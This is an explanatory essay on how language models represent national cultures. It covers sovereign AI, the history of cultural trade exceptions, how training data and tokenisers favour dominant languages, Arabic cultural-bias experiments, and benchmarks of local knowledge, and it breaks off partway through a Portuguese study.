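# National cultures in language models: cultural bias, sovereign AI and the lessons of content quotas

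## What it means for a language model to represent a nation

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies in the United States and China build most of the widely used ones, training them largely on text from a few big cultures. English made up roughly 92 to 95 per cent of the training data for two older American models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 3, according to *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) of Seoul National University. People in smaller countries use these models to write letters, revise for exams and look things up, and their governments have begun to ask whether the models represent their countries properly.

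A language model can represent a nation by containing accurate information about it, as a map does, or by answering as its people would, as a delegate does. A model could do one well and the other badly, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from not distinguishing the two.

### The training vocabulary

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common English word is usually one token, while a rarer word may take several. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

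Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs a very large corpus of web pages, books and other text through the model. At each position in the text, the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to give the actual next token a higher probability. If a model can name Norway's national day, it learned to do so because enough passages in the corpus made "17 May" a good prediction, not because someone entered the date by hand.

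Continued pretraining applies the same procedure to an existing model, using new text such as a collection in Thai. It costs far less than training a new model because the existing one has already learned grammar and general knowledge.

Later, in post-training, developers give the model example answers to imitate. They also have people or other models compare answers, and they adjust the model towards the preferred ones. This stage turns a predictor of web text into an assistant with a tone, a set of refusals and a particular way of giving advice, so whoever writes the examples and compares the answers has some influence over what counts as a good answer.

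The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, also called weights, so that others can download the model and train it further. With a closed model, users can only send questions to the company's servers. Open weights let organisations with modest budgets adapt a model to their own country. The Thai company SCBX continued the pretraining of Llama 3 on Thai text to make Typhoon-Llama3, and the research centre AI Sweden did the same with Nordic text to make Nordic-Llama3.

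### Three complaints that people run together

The simplest complaint is that a model lacks facts about a country. In one test question, Chae and colleagues asked their models which of Dano, Chilseok, Hansik and Chuseok was not among the four major holidays of Joseon, the kingdom that ruled Korea from 1392 to 1897. The answer is Chilseok, and anyone with a history book can show that a different answer, such as "Hansik", is wrong.

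A different complaint is that a model expresses values that are unusual in the user's country. Suppose a woman in Hanoi asks whether to take a job abroad when her widowed father wants her at home, and the model replies that she has to live her own life and should set boundaries. No history book settles whether that is good advice. The objection is that the model offers as plain common sense something that most people around her might find cold. To make the objection stick, a critic needs evidence of what people in Vietnam actually think, and also has to decide which of them to count. ("Express" is meant thinly here: the model's answers lean one way, whether or not there is anything behind them that deserves the name of a value.)

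The last complaint is about what users produce with a model's help. A student in Lagos might write a story about a wedding and ask a model to improve it. The model might cut the uncles' long speeches, drop a Yoruba proverb and end with the couple exchanging private vows. If the student accepted these changes, the story would move towards a foreign norm, even though the model had made no factual error and given no opinion. Finding out how often this happens requires comparing what people write with and without the model, because inspecting the model alone cannot establish it.

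One of these complaints can apply to a model when another does not apply at all. A model might answer every question about Joseon holidays correctly and still give the family advice a Californian counsellor would give. A remedy for one complaint may also do nothing for another. For example, adding a national encyclopedia to the training corpus should help with facts, but it is much less clear that this would change the advice, because some of that comes from post-training.

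Facts and values are hard to separate here because a people's values are themselves facts about that people. Chae and colleagues also gave their models a question from a business traveller bound for Thailand, who had heard that Thai culture regards some parts of the body as high and others as low, and who wanted to avoid giving offence. A good answer requires knowledge of Thai norms but not a preference for them. Native speakers rated such answers from 1 to 5 for "socio-cultural alignment", which covered both fit with local norms and general understanding, so a low score could reflect either a lack of knowledge about the custom or a leaning towards another culture's customs.

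### Nation, language and culture

Text on the internet is roughly sorted by language, which software can easily detect, but not by nation. Developers and researchers therefore tend to use language as a proxy for country. In *Large language models as attributes of statehood*, an essay for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) traces this equation to the philosopher Johann Gottfried von Herder, who wrote in the late 18th century that every nation is one people with its own language. Kayser-Bril notes that Herder wrote before the creation of Belgium, which has several official languages. In many other places, the state came first and then codified its language, as Montenegro did with Montenegrin.

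The problem with equating a nation with its language is hardest to notice where a small country shares a language with a big neighbour. Austria has about a ninth of Germany's population, so any large corpus of German text probably comes mostly from Germany. A model trained on it could be fluent and still write "Januar" where Austrians write "Jänner", or answer an Austrian's question about tenancy with German law. New Zealand is in a similar position next to Australia, and Uruguay next to Argentina. These countries would need more text from the nation itself, which is harder to pick out than text in the national language. More text in the language alone would not obviously help them.

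Countries with several languages have the opposite difficulty. India's BharatGen project aims at data that reflect the country's many languages, so the "national" model has to be multilingual. Spain has both problems. In 2022 its government allocated €1 billion over five years to a plan for the "Spanish languages". According to Kayser-Bril, the plan's explicit ambition is to dominate AI services in Latin America, where Spanish is the language of many other nations. Kayser-Bril suspects a second ambition, which is to use money for Basque, Galician, Valencian and Catalan to outdo regional governments that lean towards independence. Some languages have no state at all, and a community may have reasons not to want a model to represent it. When developers built a model fluent in Romani, it raised fears that it could help the police listen in on Roma people.

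The same slippage affects research. Chae and colleagues tested six languages, each standing for one country. Their English questions draw on the citizenship test of the United States and their French ones on the naturalisation exam for France, so a high score in French shows knowledge of France but not necessarily of Senegal or Quebec. For Norway they used questions in Bokmål, one of two official written forms of Norwegian, and the model closest to being Norway's own came from Sweden. The tests still have value, but the claim that a model "knows French culture" is narrower than it seems.

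### What counts as a sovereign model

Governments that are unhappy with foreign models increasingly talk of building "sovereign" ones. When Chae and colleagues went looking for a definition in the academic literature, they concluded that no universally accepted one exists. They then read policy reports, industry memos, interviews and government plans to see how people use the term in practice, and settled on three criteria. A sovereign model:

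- comes primarily from domestic companies or institutions, typically ones with close ties to a national AI agenda or to public funding;
- learns from data that its developers sourced locally, or selected to reflect the country's languages, culture and values;
- has a public image, explicit or implicit, as a national alternative to the globally dominant and mostly English-centred models.

This definition is usable but loose. It does not require developers to start from scratch, so Typhoon-Llama3 and Nordic-Llama3 qualify despite being built on an American model. Outsiders often cannot check the data criterion, because the developers of most sovereign models do not disclose their training data. The image criterion makes sovereignty depend partly on how developers present their models. The Seoul team count a model from the French company Mistral AI as sovereign largely because the company talks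 about European data sovereignty and technological autonomy. They also cite the company's name, which comes from a wind in southern France. They count Qwen2, from China's Alibaba, because its developers emphasized Chinese-language tests so heavily.

The definition also leaves open whether a sovereign model achieves its purpose. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has promoted sovereign AI by saying it "codifies your culture". But in the Seoul team's tests, home-grown models did not always do better than foreign ones on knowledge of their own country.

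In policy, people use "sovereignty" much more broadly. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) of Stanford University, in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, call AI sovereignty "systematically underspecified". The term can refer to national language models, domestic chip factories or rules that keep data inside the country. Some people use it to mean complete self-sufficiency, which the researchers consider practically impossible. They define it as a state's capacity to act deliberately and make independent decisions about how it develops, deploys and governs AI. They also find that most "sovereign" products from smaller companies are built on foreign technology.

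The Stanford definition leaves out culture, which seems right because control and cultural fit are separate benefits. A government might have firm control over an open-weight foreign model running on its own machines, even if the model contains little knowledge of the country. It might also commission a model trained heavily on national literature but depend on a foreign supplier for every chip. When the head of Serbia's e-government services announced a national model in January 2026 as an instrument of "state sovereignty", the phrase referred to control, which does not guarantee cultural fit.

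### The cultural exception

The idea that a country may shield its culture from foreign competition is much older than language models. After the First World War, Hollywood overtook European cinema, and many European governments responded by limiting film imports or reserving screen time for domestic films. *Trade versus Culture* (Burri, 2013) recounts how the countries that drew up the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1947 made room for such measures with a special article on films. The reasoning was that a film is a product that also carries a people's identity, so the ordinary rules of open trade should not fully apply to it.

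The dispute came to a head in the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that began in 1986 and extended trade rules from goods to services. In 1989 the European Community had adopted a directive called "Television Without Frontiers", with a content quota (a legal minimum share of domestic works) that reserved most entertainment airtime for European programmes "where practicable". When the directive was being planned, more than 70 per cent of the fiction on European television was American, according to Grant's *'Jurassic' Trade Dispute*, a 1995 law-review article. European negotiators, led by France, with Germany and Britain less keen, wanted to exempt the quota and their film subsidies from the new rules. They argued that markets in culture fail without state help and that American entertainment was eroding European identity. The Americans, who had an annual entertainment trade surplus of $8 billion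 at stake, called this disguised protectionism. They pointed out that "national" and "culture" are hard to define, and said that viewers should choose for themselves.

In October 1993 President Clinton insisted that any accord must include film and television. Jacques Toubon, the French culture minister, said France would not sign one that did. Clinton gave way rather than lose the whole round, and the talks closed on 15 December 1993 with an agreement to disagree.

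Grant describes the outcome as an exclusion of the audiovisual sector. Burri points out, more exactly, that the treaty texts contain no cultural exception. The new agreement on services let each country choose which sectors to open, and the European Union made no commitments on film and television. This gave it an exception in practice, though further rounds of liberalisation could erode it. The American objection about definitions still applies, because anyone who wants a model to contain a fair share of Austrian text has to say which texts are Austrian.

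Supporters of the exception then took their case to UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, which adopted the *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* in 2005. According to Ruiz Fabri's introduction to the *Convention* for the United Nations, 148 states voted for it, two voted against and four abstained. It came into force in March 2007. Its preamble states the central idea, that cultural goods and services "must therefore not be treated as solely having commercial value". Article 6 lets states pay subsidies and create opportunities for domestic works among all those on offer in their territory, including through rules on language.

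The convention has limits that matter for applying it to AI. States may not use it to restrict human rights, including people's ability to choose what they watch and read, and Article 20 leaves their duties under other treaties, including trade agreements, unchanged. The convention ties culture to "groups and societies", including minorities and indigenous peoples, but gives the powers to states. It also defines cultural expressions as the results of human creativity, which fits the novels in a training corpus better than it fits a model's output.

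The convention's parties are now trying to update it. In June 2025 they agreed to study a binding protocol on the digital environment and to revise their guidelines in light of generative AI, according to CDCE (2025), a Canadian coalition of cultural organisations that campaigns for the protocol. In February 2026 the convention's governing committee recommended that the parties adopt such a protocol, according to IFCCD (2026), the international federation of such coalitions. CDCE estimates that they could adopt it as early as 2029.

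The worry behind these efforts is mostly about sameness. In OIF's *Appel de Phnom Penh* (2026), the leaders of the French-speaking bloc wrote of fears that digital technologies would lead to cultural homogenisation and linguistic uniformity. They did not single out language models, and they also asked for more cooperation on using AI responsibly to document and conserve their heritage.

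## How training text and word splitting favour dominant cultures

Before a model is pretrained, people publish text, a crawler collects some of it, developers filter and mix what the crawler found, and a program called a tokeniser splits the result into tokens. This process tends to put smaller cultures at a disadvantage. A shortage of text explains much of the disadvantage, but experiments in Arabic found other causes that more text alone would probably not remove.

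### From the web to the training mix

Many developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected regularly since 2008, when they assemble training text. Filtered text from it goes into the most widely used models, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.6 per cent of pages in the July 2026 crawl, compared with 1.35 per cent for Turkish, 0.70 per cent for Persian and 0.65 per cent for Arabic. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, gives Common Crawl shares of 1.15 per cent for Czech, 0.010 per cent for Tagalog and 0.003 per cent for Maltese.

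These shares have little to do with how many people speak each language. Arabic has hundreds of millions of speakers and Czech has about ten million. Tagalog has a tiny share because the Philippine internet is mostly in English, so the crawl may still contain a good deal about Philippine life in English.

A crawl is also only a sample of the web. Common Crawl itself acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, an estimate covering the whole web, puts English at 20.1 per cent of pages and Chinese at 19.0. If that is roughly right, the crawl doubles the English share before any developer touches it. (A figure of about half, which people often quote, refers to websites rather than pages: W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) has English at 49.5 per cent in August 2026.)

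Developers then decide how much of each language to keep. Few disclose this, but Nvidia publishes fairly detailed recipes for its Nemotron models. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that multilingual text made up 5 per cent of the mix for Nemotron 3 Nano. The developers of the German-English model raised German to 7.2 per cent in their main training phase, which is still a small share for a model intended for both languages. Both mixes also contain a lot of code and mathematics, so the rest is not all English prose.

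Developers set aside no share of the training data for many languages. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists 19 languages in its multilingual data, including Danish, Swedish and Finnish but not Norwegian. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes a much larger model, lists only 11 and drops the Nordic languages, Polish, Dutch, Czech and Thai. European developers tend to be more generous, but English still dominates. *MrBERT* (2026), which describes a family of models for analysing text, reports 4.12 trillion English tokens out of 6.11 trillion (67 per cent) and about 7 billion Norwegian tokens (0.1 per cent), a ratio of almost 600 to one.

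The Swiss public model Apertus goes furthest in covering many languages. Its first version was trained on 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). But a corpus can still be uneven when it excludes English. In FineWeb-2, the non-English web corpus that Apertus draws on, Russian makes up 13.3 per cent of documents and Standard Arabic 1.3 per cent (*Apertus*, 2025).

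The tokeniser can then shrink a language's share again. Its vocabulary is built by merging the character sequences that occur most often in a sample of text. If the sample is English, common English words become single tokens while Tamil words break into many small pieces, so less Tamil text fits within any limit counted in tokens. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which an English-only tokeniser made Tamil's share of the text used in training 41 per cent lower than its share of the text selected for training. That is an extreme case, but tokenisers built on a balanced sample also shifted languages' shares. The largest changes were a 23 per cent fall for Hungarian and a 38 per cent rise for Chinese.

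### Measuring cultural fit in Arabic

*Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) introduces CAMeL, a test set built to find out how such corpora affect a model's output. It contains 20,368 Arab and Western names, dishes, drinks, cities and other items, and 628 Arabic sentences from Twitter with one item blanked out. In 250 of the sentences, only an Arab item makes sense, for instance because the writer has just mentioned cooking Arab food. The others would suit an item from anywhere.

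A language model gives each candidate a probability of filling the gap, so the researchers could compare candidates in pairs. Their Cultural Bias Score is the percentage of pairs in which the Western item comes out likelier, in sentences where only an Arab one fits. For a single Arab item *a*:

CBS(*a*) = 100 × (number of pairs (*b*, *t*) for which P(*b* | *t*) > P(*a* | *t*)) ÷ (*K* × *M*)

Here *t* is one of *K* sentences, *b* is one of *M* Western alternatives, and P(*b* | *t*) is the probability that the model fills the gap in *t* with *b*. For the dish makloube, two sentences and 50 Western dishes, such as lasagne and burgers, give 100 comparisons. If the model rates the Western dish as more probable than makloube 35 times in the first sentence and 25 times in the second, the score is 60 per cent. The researchers then average the scores over many Arab items.

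A model that used the context properly would score close to 0. The 16 models in the study mostly scored between 40 and 60, about the same as in the neutral sentences. Random ranking would give about 50, so these scores are better evidence that the models ignored the cultural clue than that they strongly favoured the West. The test also slightly disadvantaged GPT-type models, because they received only the words before the gap and missed any clue after it.

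Adding a few Arab examples before the sentence lowered the score for most models, while adding the tag "[Arab]" had little effect. The problem also occurs in other languages. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test in nine Asian languages on four newer open-weight models, which rated the Western item more likely in 30 to 40 per cent of cases.

The models showed related faults when they wrote freely. Some added alcohol when completing Arabic sentences about going for a drink after prayer. When Naous and colleagues asked for stories about a named character, those about men with Arab names used the word "poor" more often, and many began by saying the man was born into a poor and modest family.

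### Arabic text with Western contents

Perhaps most surprisingly, models trained only on Arabic also did badly. They generally scored somewhat better than the multilingual ones, but still around 40 per cent or more. Naous and colleagues suspected that the Arabic text itself was the cause. They trained a very simple model, which only counts four-word sequences, on each of six Arabic corpora, so that its score would reflect the contents of the corpus. Arabic Wikipedia scored as the most Western, followed by international news and web crawls. Local news and tweets were the least Western.

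The Wikipedia result is awkward because developers value Wikipedia as clean, high-quality text, yet many of its Arabic articles are about Western subjects. To explain the web crawl results, the researchers cite other work showing that much of the web is machine translation, some of it presumably from English. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of their own corpora was translated.

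Developers now deliberately produce large amounts of translated text. Nvidia machine-translated English documents into 22 Indian languages, which yielded about 2.83 trillion tokens (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). It has so far used very little of this text. One training stage of 100 billion tokens set aside 10 billion for Indian-language text, some of it translated and some originally written in those languages. Scores on five Indian-language tests rose by 5.0 to 9.8 points after that stage. But four of the five tests are translations of English-language tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge, so the gains mostly show that the model became better at working in these languages, and are weak evidence that it learned more about India.

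Smaller European languages are in a similar position. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) offers 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, all translated from one sample of 155 million English documents, and it is the largest open training corpus for many of these languages. A model trained mainly on this text would produce fluent sentences about whatever English-language websites happened to discuss. Training on translated text may also reduce a model's quality. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that translated instruction data made its developers' first Tamil model worse. For the next one, they capped translated Tamil at about 1.5 billion of the 8.8 billion tokens available.

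Text from inside a country can be lopsided too. State media supply 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian ones, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). A developer who added more Uyghur web text would also add a lot of government output.

### Why very common Arab names did worse

*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) found that models do better on Arab names that appear more often in their training text, but only up to a point, so scarcity does not fully explain the bias. The paper extended the test set to 58,086 items, each in both Arabic and English, and 367 contexts. Researchers can use this new version, CAMeL-2, to give a model the same sentence about the same town in both languages and compare the results.

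Models generally handled Arab items better in English. Their Cultural Bias Scores fell in nearly all cases, to between 15 and 30 per cent for personal names and places. Naous and Xu also set two reading tasks. Chat-type models had to pick out the dish, town or name from a passage, and their score is the percentage of correct answers. Older text-analysis models had to label the names in a sentence, and their score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and drops for both missed names and false alarms. The table shows how many points higher one model of each type scored on Western items than on Arab ones. A minus sign means that it scored higher on the Arab ones.

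| Type of item | Llama 3.3 70B, in Arabic (accuracy) | Llama 3.3 70B, in English (accuracy) | XLM-R, in Arabic (F1) | XLM-R, in English (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 14.9 | 1.3 | 27.3 | 6.2 |
| Women's names | 14.0 | −0.7 | 20.4 | −1.5 |
| Sports clubs | 10.4 | 3.3 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Food | 0.6 | 2.4 | 9.8 | −1.1 |
| Authors | −2.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.7 |

Llama's large gaps are for places, women's names and sports clubs, but it did slightly better on Arab authors than on Western ones, even in Arabic.

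Naous and Xu counted how often each Arab item occurs in mC4, a large public web corpus, to see whether frequency affected accuracy. Models did poorly on items with fewer than ten occurrences and best on those with roughly 1,000 to 100,000. Accuracy was lower for items with more than a million occurrences, and the drop was much steeper in Arabic than in English.

The reason seems to be that many of the most common Arab "names" are also ordinary words. Makloube means "flipped", and the name of one town is also the word for "proposed". Arabic has no capital letters to mark the difference, so a model reading it faces the same problem as someone looking for English towns like Reading, Battle and Deal in a text without capitals. The researchers measured how much common names vary in part of speech, where 0 means that a word is always used the same way. The Arabic names scored 0.80 bits and the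 English ones, with their capitals, 0.10.

They then looked up the 100 most frequent places in each Arab country in a dictionary to see which names had other meanings. Even the largest models barely reached 70 per cent accuracy on places whose names did, while most models reached nearly 90 per cent on the rest. Llama did best on the Comoros, where place names come from Comorian and have no other meaning in Arabic. Its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent in countries where many places are named with ordinary Arabic words. Accuracy on Western places stayed near 90 per cent throughout, and Western words such as "lasagna" and "London" are easy to spot in Arabic partly because they are foreign.

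Persian, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish add to the confusion because they also use the Arabic script, and multilingual models learn from all of them. The name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane, for example, is written the same way as the Persian word for "weight". Models were less accurate on places and dishes whose names appeared more often in these other languages. Accuracy on people's names fell less, probably because they are often names in those languages too.

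Tokenisation makes ambiguous words harder to interpret. Tokenisers merge frequent sequences, so a very common word becomes a single token. The model then starts with the same representation whether the word is a town's name or an adjective, and can tell them apart only from the surrounding words. Models did worse on single-token place names, especially ambiguous ones, than on names split into several tokens. Medium-sized Arabic vocabularies worked best. The problem was clearest in ARBERT, an Arabic-only model whose large vocabulary turns many words into single tokens. Its gap between Western and Arab places was 28.9 F1 points, slightly wider than the gap for the multilingual XLM-R.

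This suggests that more Arabic text alone would not cure the bias. It should help with a village that appears five times on the whole web. But when a town's name is also an adjective and already appears millions of times, more text would add more uses of both. Developers with a larger Arabic corpus may also be tempted to use a larger Arabic vocabulary, with more whole-word tokens. Larger models did better on both ambiguous and unambiguous names, so some of the difficulty may fade as models grow.

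Results from India also suggest that extra text helps most in the languages that had the least to begin with. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) reports that 120 billion tokens of continued pretraining, 45 per cent of them in Indian languages, raised the model's score on an Indian knowledge test by 14.4 points in Kannada, which had started lowest. The score in Hindi, which had started far ahead of the other Indian languages, fell by 1.8 points.

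I would not put the whole Arabic problem down to ambiguous words, however.

Food and drink also had high Cultural Bias Scores in English, where makloube has only one meaning. Naous and Xu compared existing models instead of retraining one with a different tokeniser, so it is hard to separate the effect of single tokens from that of frequency. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may be better at telling word senses apart. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) also cites cases in which models gave the right cultural information in the local language but not in English, so English is not always the better language to ask in.

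### Do models work through English?

Some researchers suspect a deeper cause, which is that models process other languages through something close to English. A model transforms its input in a series of layers and converts only the last layer's result into a token. A technique called the logit lens applies that conversion to the results of earlier layers, to show which token each is closest to.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied four open-weight models from 2024. When Llama 3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, its middle layers were closest to the English words "water", "lake" and "sun", and the French words appeared only in later layers. Small grammatical words such as "du" mostly did not pass through English. The researchers had each model generate 720 sentences and counted how often words passed through English. In Mandarin,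 the share was 71 per cent in Gemma 2, the least multilingual of the four, and 41 per cent in Aya-23, which was trained on 23 languages.

The logit lens only shows a resemblance, so the team also added a set of numbers to a model's internal state to push its output towards a topic, such as animals. Numbers derived from English sentences generally worked better than those from the language the model was writing in, which suggests that the English-like stage affects the output.

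English-centred processing does not necessarily make a model's output culturally English. An internal state can be closest to the token "wedding" and still lead to a paragraph about a henna night. The English label may just reflect how many English tokens the vocabulary contains, or the concept behind it may have formed around white dresses and speeches by the best man. Schut and colleagues connect English-centred processing with the cultural biases others have reported, but they did not test the connection.

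The Arabic results count against the simplest version of the idea. ARBERT was trained only on Arabic, so it had no English to work through, yet it had one of the widest gaps. The multilingual models also did better on Arab places when the passage was in English. But picking a town out of a passage is a narrow task. English-like processing might matter more when a model chooses which customs to mention in a story or what advice to give, though post-training also affects those choices. A more direct test would be to weaken the English component inside a model and see whether its Cultural Bias Score falls.

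Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can already change the language of that reasoning. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by starting the reasoning with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking", and shows that the choice of language affects how varied the answers are. More varied answers are not necessarily truer to any particular culture, but the method would make it fairly easy to check whether a model still suggests drinking beer after prayer when it reasons in Arabic.

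## What models know about smaller countries

The Arabic experiments examined one culture in depth. To compare how well models know different countries, researchers need questions about many of them. They can translate an existing exam, collect each country's own exams, or ask residents to write questions about daily life. These methods measure different things, so a model can score very well on one test and poorly on another.

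### Where the questions come from

The cheapest way to test a model in another language is to translate an English test. Developers most often translate MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) provides a version in 42 languages, with part of the translation checked by people. Annotators also reviewed 2,850 of the questions and marked 28 per cent as requiring knowledge of a particular culture, place or dialect. Of the questions that required cultural knowledge, 86.5 per cent concerned the West, and most of those concerned the United States. A model can therefore score well in Yoruba if it reads the language fluently and can answer questions about American law. Because every language gets the same questions, the test can't show which country a model has learned most about.

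Local exams test knowledge of a country more directly. For *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 197,243 questions, in their original languages, from school exams, driving tests and professional licensing exams in 52 countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model they tested, got about 77 per cent right overall, but only 54.1 per cent on Greek medical licensing exams and 43.2 per cent on Persian professional certification exams. Those exams might just be hard. History allows a fairer comparison, because many countries test pupils on both their own history and the world's. GPT-4o did better on world history than on local history in every language except Telugu.

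*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests what models know about everyday life in 16 countries and regions. Its 500 question templates, written with the help of residents, include one asking for a common snack for preschool children. Five people from each place answered every question, and a model's short answer counted as correct if it matched any of theirs. Each place gets the same questions, so the scores can be compared. Sixteen models averaged 79.2 per cent on the United States in English and 12.2 per cent on Ethiopia in Amharic. The models' weak Amharic explains part of that gap, since they did better when asked in English about places whose languages have the least text online.

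*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removed the language problem by writing everything in English. It kept a question only if at least four out of five residents agreed on the answer. The best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 89.6 per cent on the multiple-choice version, close to the human score of 92.4. A second version presented the four options separately, as true or false, and gave credit only if all four answers were right. On this version, o1 scored about 61 per cent.

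Multiple-choice questions overstate what models know. Picking the option whose wording is statistically closest to the country's name scores 40 per cent, even without the question. But the stricter version, in which a model must judge all four options correctly, makes models seem to know less than they do. A model that judged 88.5 per cent of single options correctly would get all four right only about 61 per cent of the time, if its errors were independent.

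| Benchmark | Countries or regions | Languages | Items | Best- and worst-served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global MMLU | No national sets | 42 | 589,764 | No national comparison possible |
| INCLUDE | 52 | 44 | 197,243 | Exams differ too much for a fair ranking |
| BLEnD | 16 | 13 | 52,557 | United States 79.2%, Ethiopia 12.2% (short answers) |
| CulturalBench | 45 | 1 | 1,696 | North America 57.9%, Middle East and West Asia 37.8% (true/false version, by world region) |

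### What 2026 models know

Those scores are for models from 2024 or soon after. The broadest evidence on newer models comes from *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), which expanded the exam collection to over 220,000 questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. The paper also sorts the questions by how local the answer is. A chemistry question has the same answer everywhere, while the answer to a question about speed limits depends on the country. The most useful comparison is between widely documented facts about a place, such as a major war, and knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as a folk instrument or a minor historical figure. GPT-5.5 sorted the questions, and its labels matched those of human annotators on about 80 per cent of a sample.

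The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the original language. Guessing would score 25.

| Model | Widely documented facts | Local knowledge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 75.2 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 16.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0 | 57.0 | 23.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.5 | 46.9 | 21.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.3 | 43.3 | 20.0 |
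| Gemma 3 4B | 50.5 | 36.1 | 14.4 |

Some gaps have largely closed. The best closed models get most of the widely documented facts right, and do well on exams in many languages that have little text online. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 92.2 per cent in Gujarati, 90.5 in Nepali and 86.8 in Malayalam. The four leading closed models also did 4.3 to 9.7 points better on regional questions in the original language than in English translation. Most of the open-weight models still did better in English, as the models in the Arabic experiments did. (GPT-5.5 made the translations, so some of the closed models' advantage may come from details lost along the way.)

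Local knowledge has improved less, and some African languages remain far behind. Gemini scored 46.3 per cent in Ga and 45.1 per cent in Ewe, both spoken in Ghana. It scored 23.3 per cent in Oromo, an Ethiopian language. That is slightly worse than guessing and raises doubts about the questions as well as the model. Romanou and colleagues warn against ranking countries by these scores because each country's exams cover different subjects at different levels.

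Another measure is the share of a country's questions on which 23 models together did no better than guessing in either language. It was 13.6 per cent overall, 34.2 per cent for Ghana and 30.0 per cent for Nigeria. Most of the 23 models are fairly small, so the strongest models may still be able to answer some of these questions. Language and linguistics is also the largest subject in the collection, and a question about Ga grammar may make little sense in English.

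Models do worse when they aren't given options to choose from. For *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 1,064 questions, each with one short answer, in 11 language groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 67.9 per cent right and GPT-5.5 got 55.1. Claude Opus 4.7 got only 39.5, but it declined to answer 38.8 per cent of the questions and got 21.7 per cent wrong, about half as many as GPT-5.5. Someone asking about a mourning custom might well prefer no answer to a wrong one. The overall level of the scores means little, though, because the writers tested draft questions on AI models and flagged the ones the models kept getting right.

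### Do the gaps disappear with scale?

One objection is that larger models will fill these knowledge gaps without any help from governments. The *INCLUDE-2.0* scores partly support this, since they suggest that models learn local facts late rather than never. Scores on local knowledge rose by 10.8 points between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models. Scores on widely documented facts rose by 18.0 points, so the gap widened, partly because the smallest model was not far above guessing on local questions. The gap is narrower among the leading closed models because they have fewer well-known facts left to learn.

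Factors other than size also help. Gemma 4 31B is barely larger than Gemma 3 27B but scored 10.1 points higher on local knowledge. It is a newer model, and it also reasoned before answering. A government that wants to run an open-weight model itself still faces a longer delay, since Gemma 4, the best open-weight model tested, scored 18 points below Gemini 3.5 Flash on local knowledge.

The lowest-scoring languages show little sign of progress. In Tangale, a Nigerian language, the top scorer was Mistral 7B, a small and fairly old model, with 34 per cent. When a model like that beats the leading ones, all of them are probably close to guessing. A larger model can retain more of its training text, but it cannot learn a custom that nobody has written down. Romanou and colleagues also found no reliable evidence that larger open-weight models lose less accuracy than smaller ones when moving from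 English to other languages on subjects like chemistry.

### Masterpieces and touristic clichés

Better scores are reassuring only if the questions are good, and Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* that most are not. Questions about what people "usually" do tend to invite stereotypes and have several defensible answers. One in *BLEnD* asks what young people in Spain usually drink at nightclubs. Reusing the same template in every country also produces absurd questions, such as one about the main dish at Thanksgiving in China.

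Tests built on encyclopedic facts barely separate one model from another, because novelists, Nobel laureates and famous paintings are all over the web and therefore in every developer's training data. Many such facts are also not what people regard as their culture. The researchers note that Portuguese people mostly live in buildings of three to seven floors but do not think of this as part of being Portuguese.

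They also object that the tests usually name the country, while people in Lisbon don't mention Portugal in every question they ask a chatbot. Nine students therefore wrote questions that avoid proper names and never mention Portugal, but that anyone who grew up and went to school there should be able to answer. Their guidelines give "Who was the first king?" and "What is the capital of stone soup?" as examples. The answers had to be different for speakers in Brazil and other Portuguese-speaking countries. The dataset, Tuguesice-PT, has 327 questions.

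For comparison, the team made a Portuguese version of *BLEnD* with 232 questions. They ran both tests on Llama and on Gervásio, a version of Llama that some of the same researchers had trained further for European Portuguese. Then they repeated the tests, instructing the models to assume the context of Portuguese culture.

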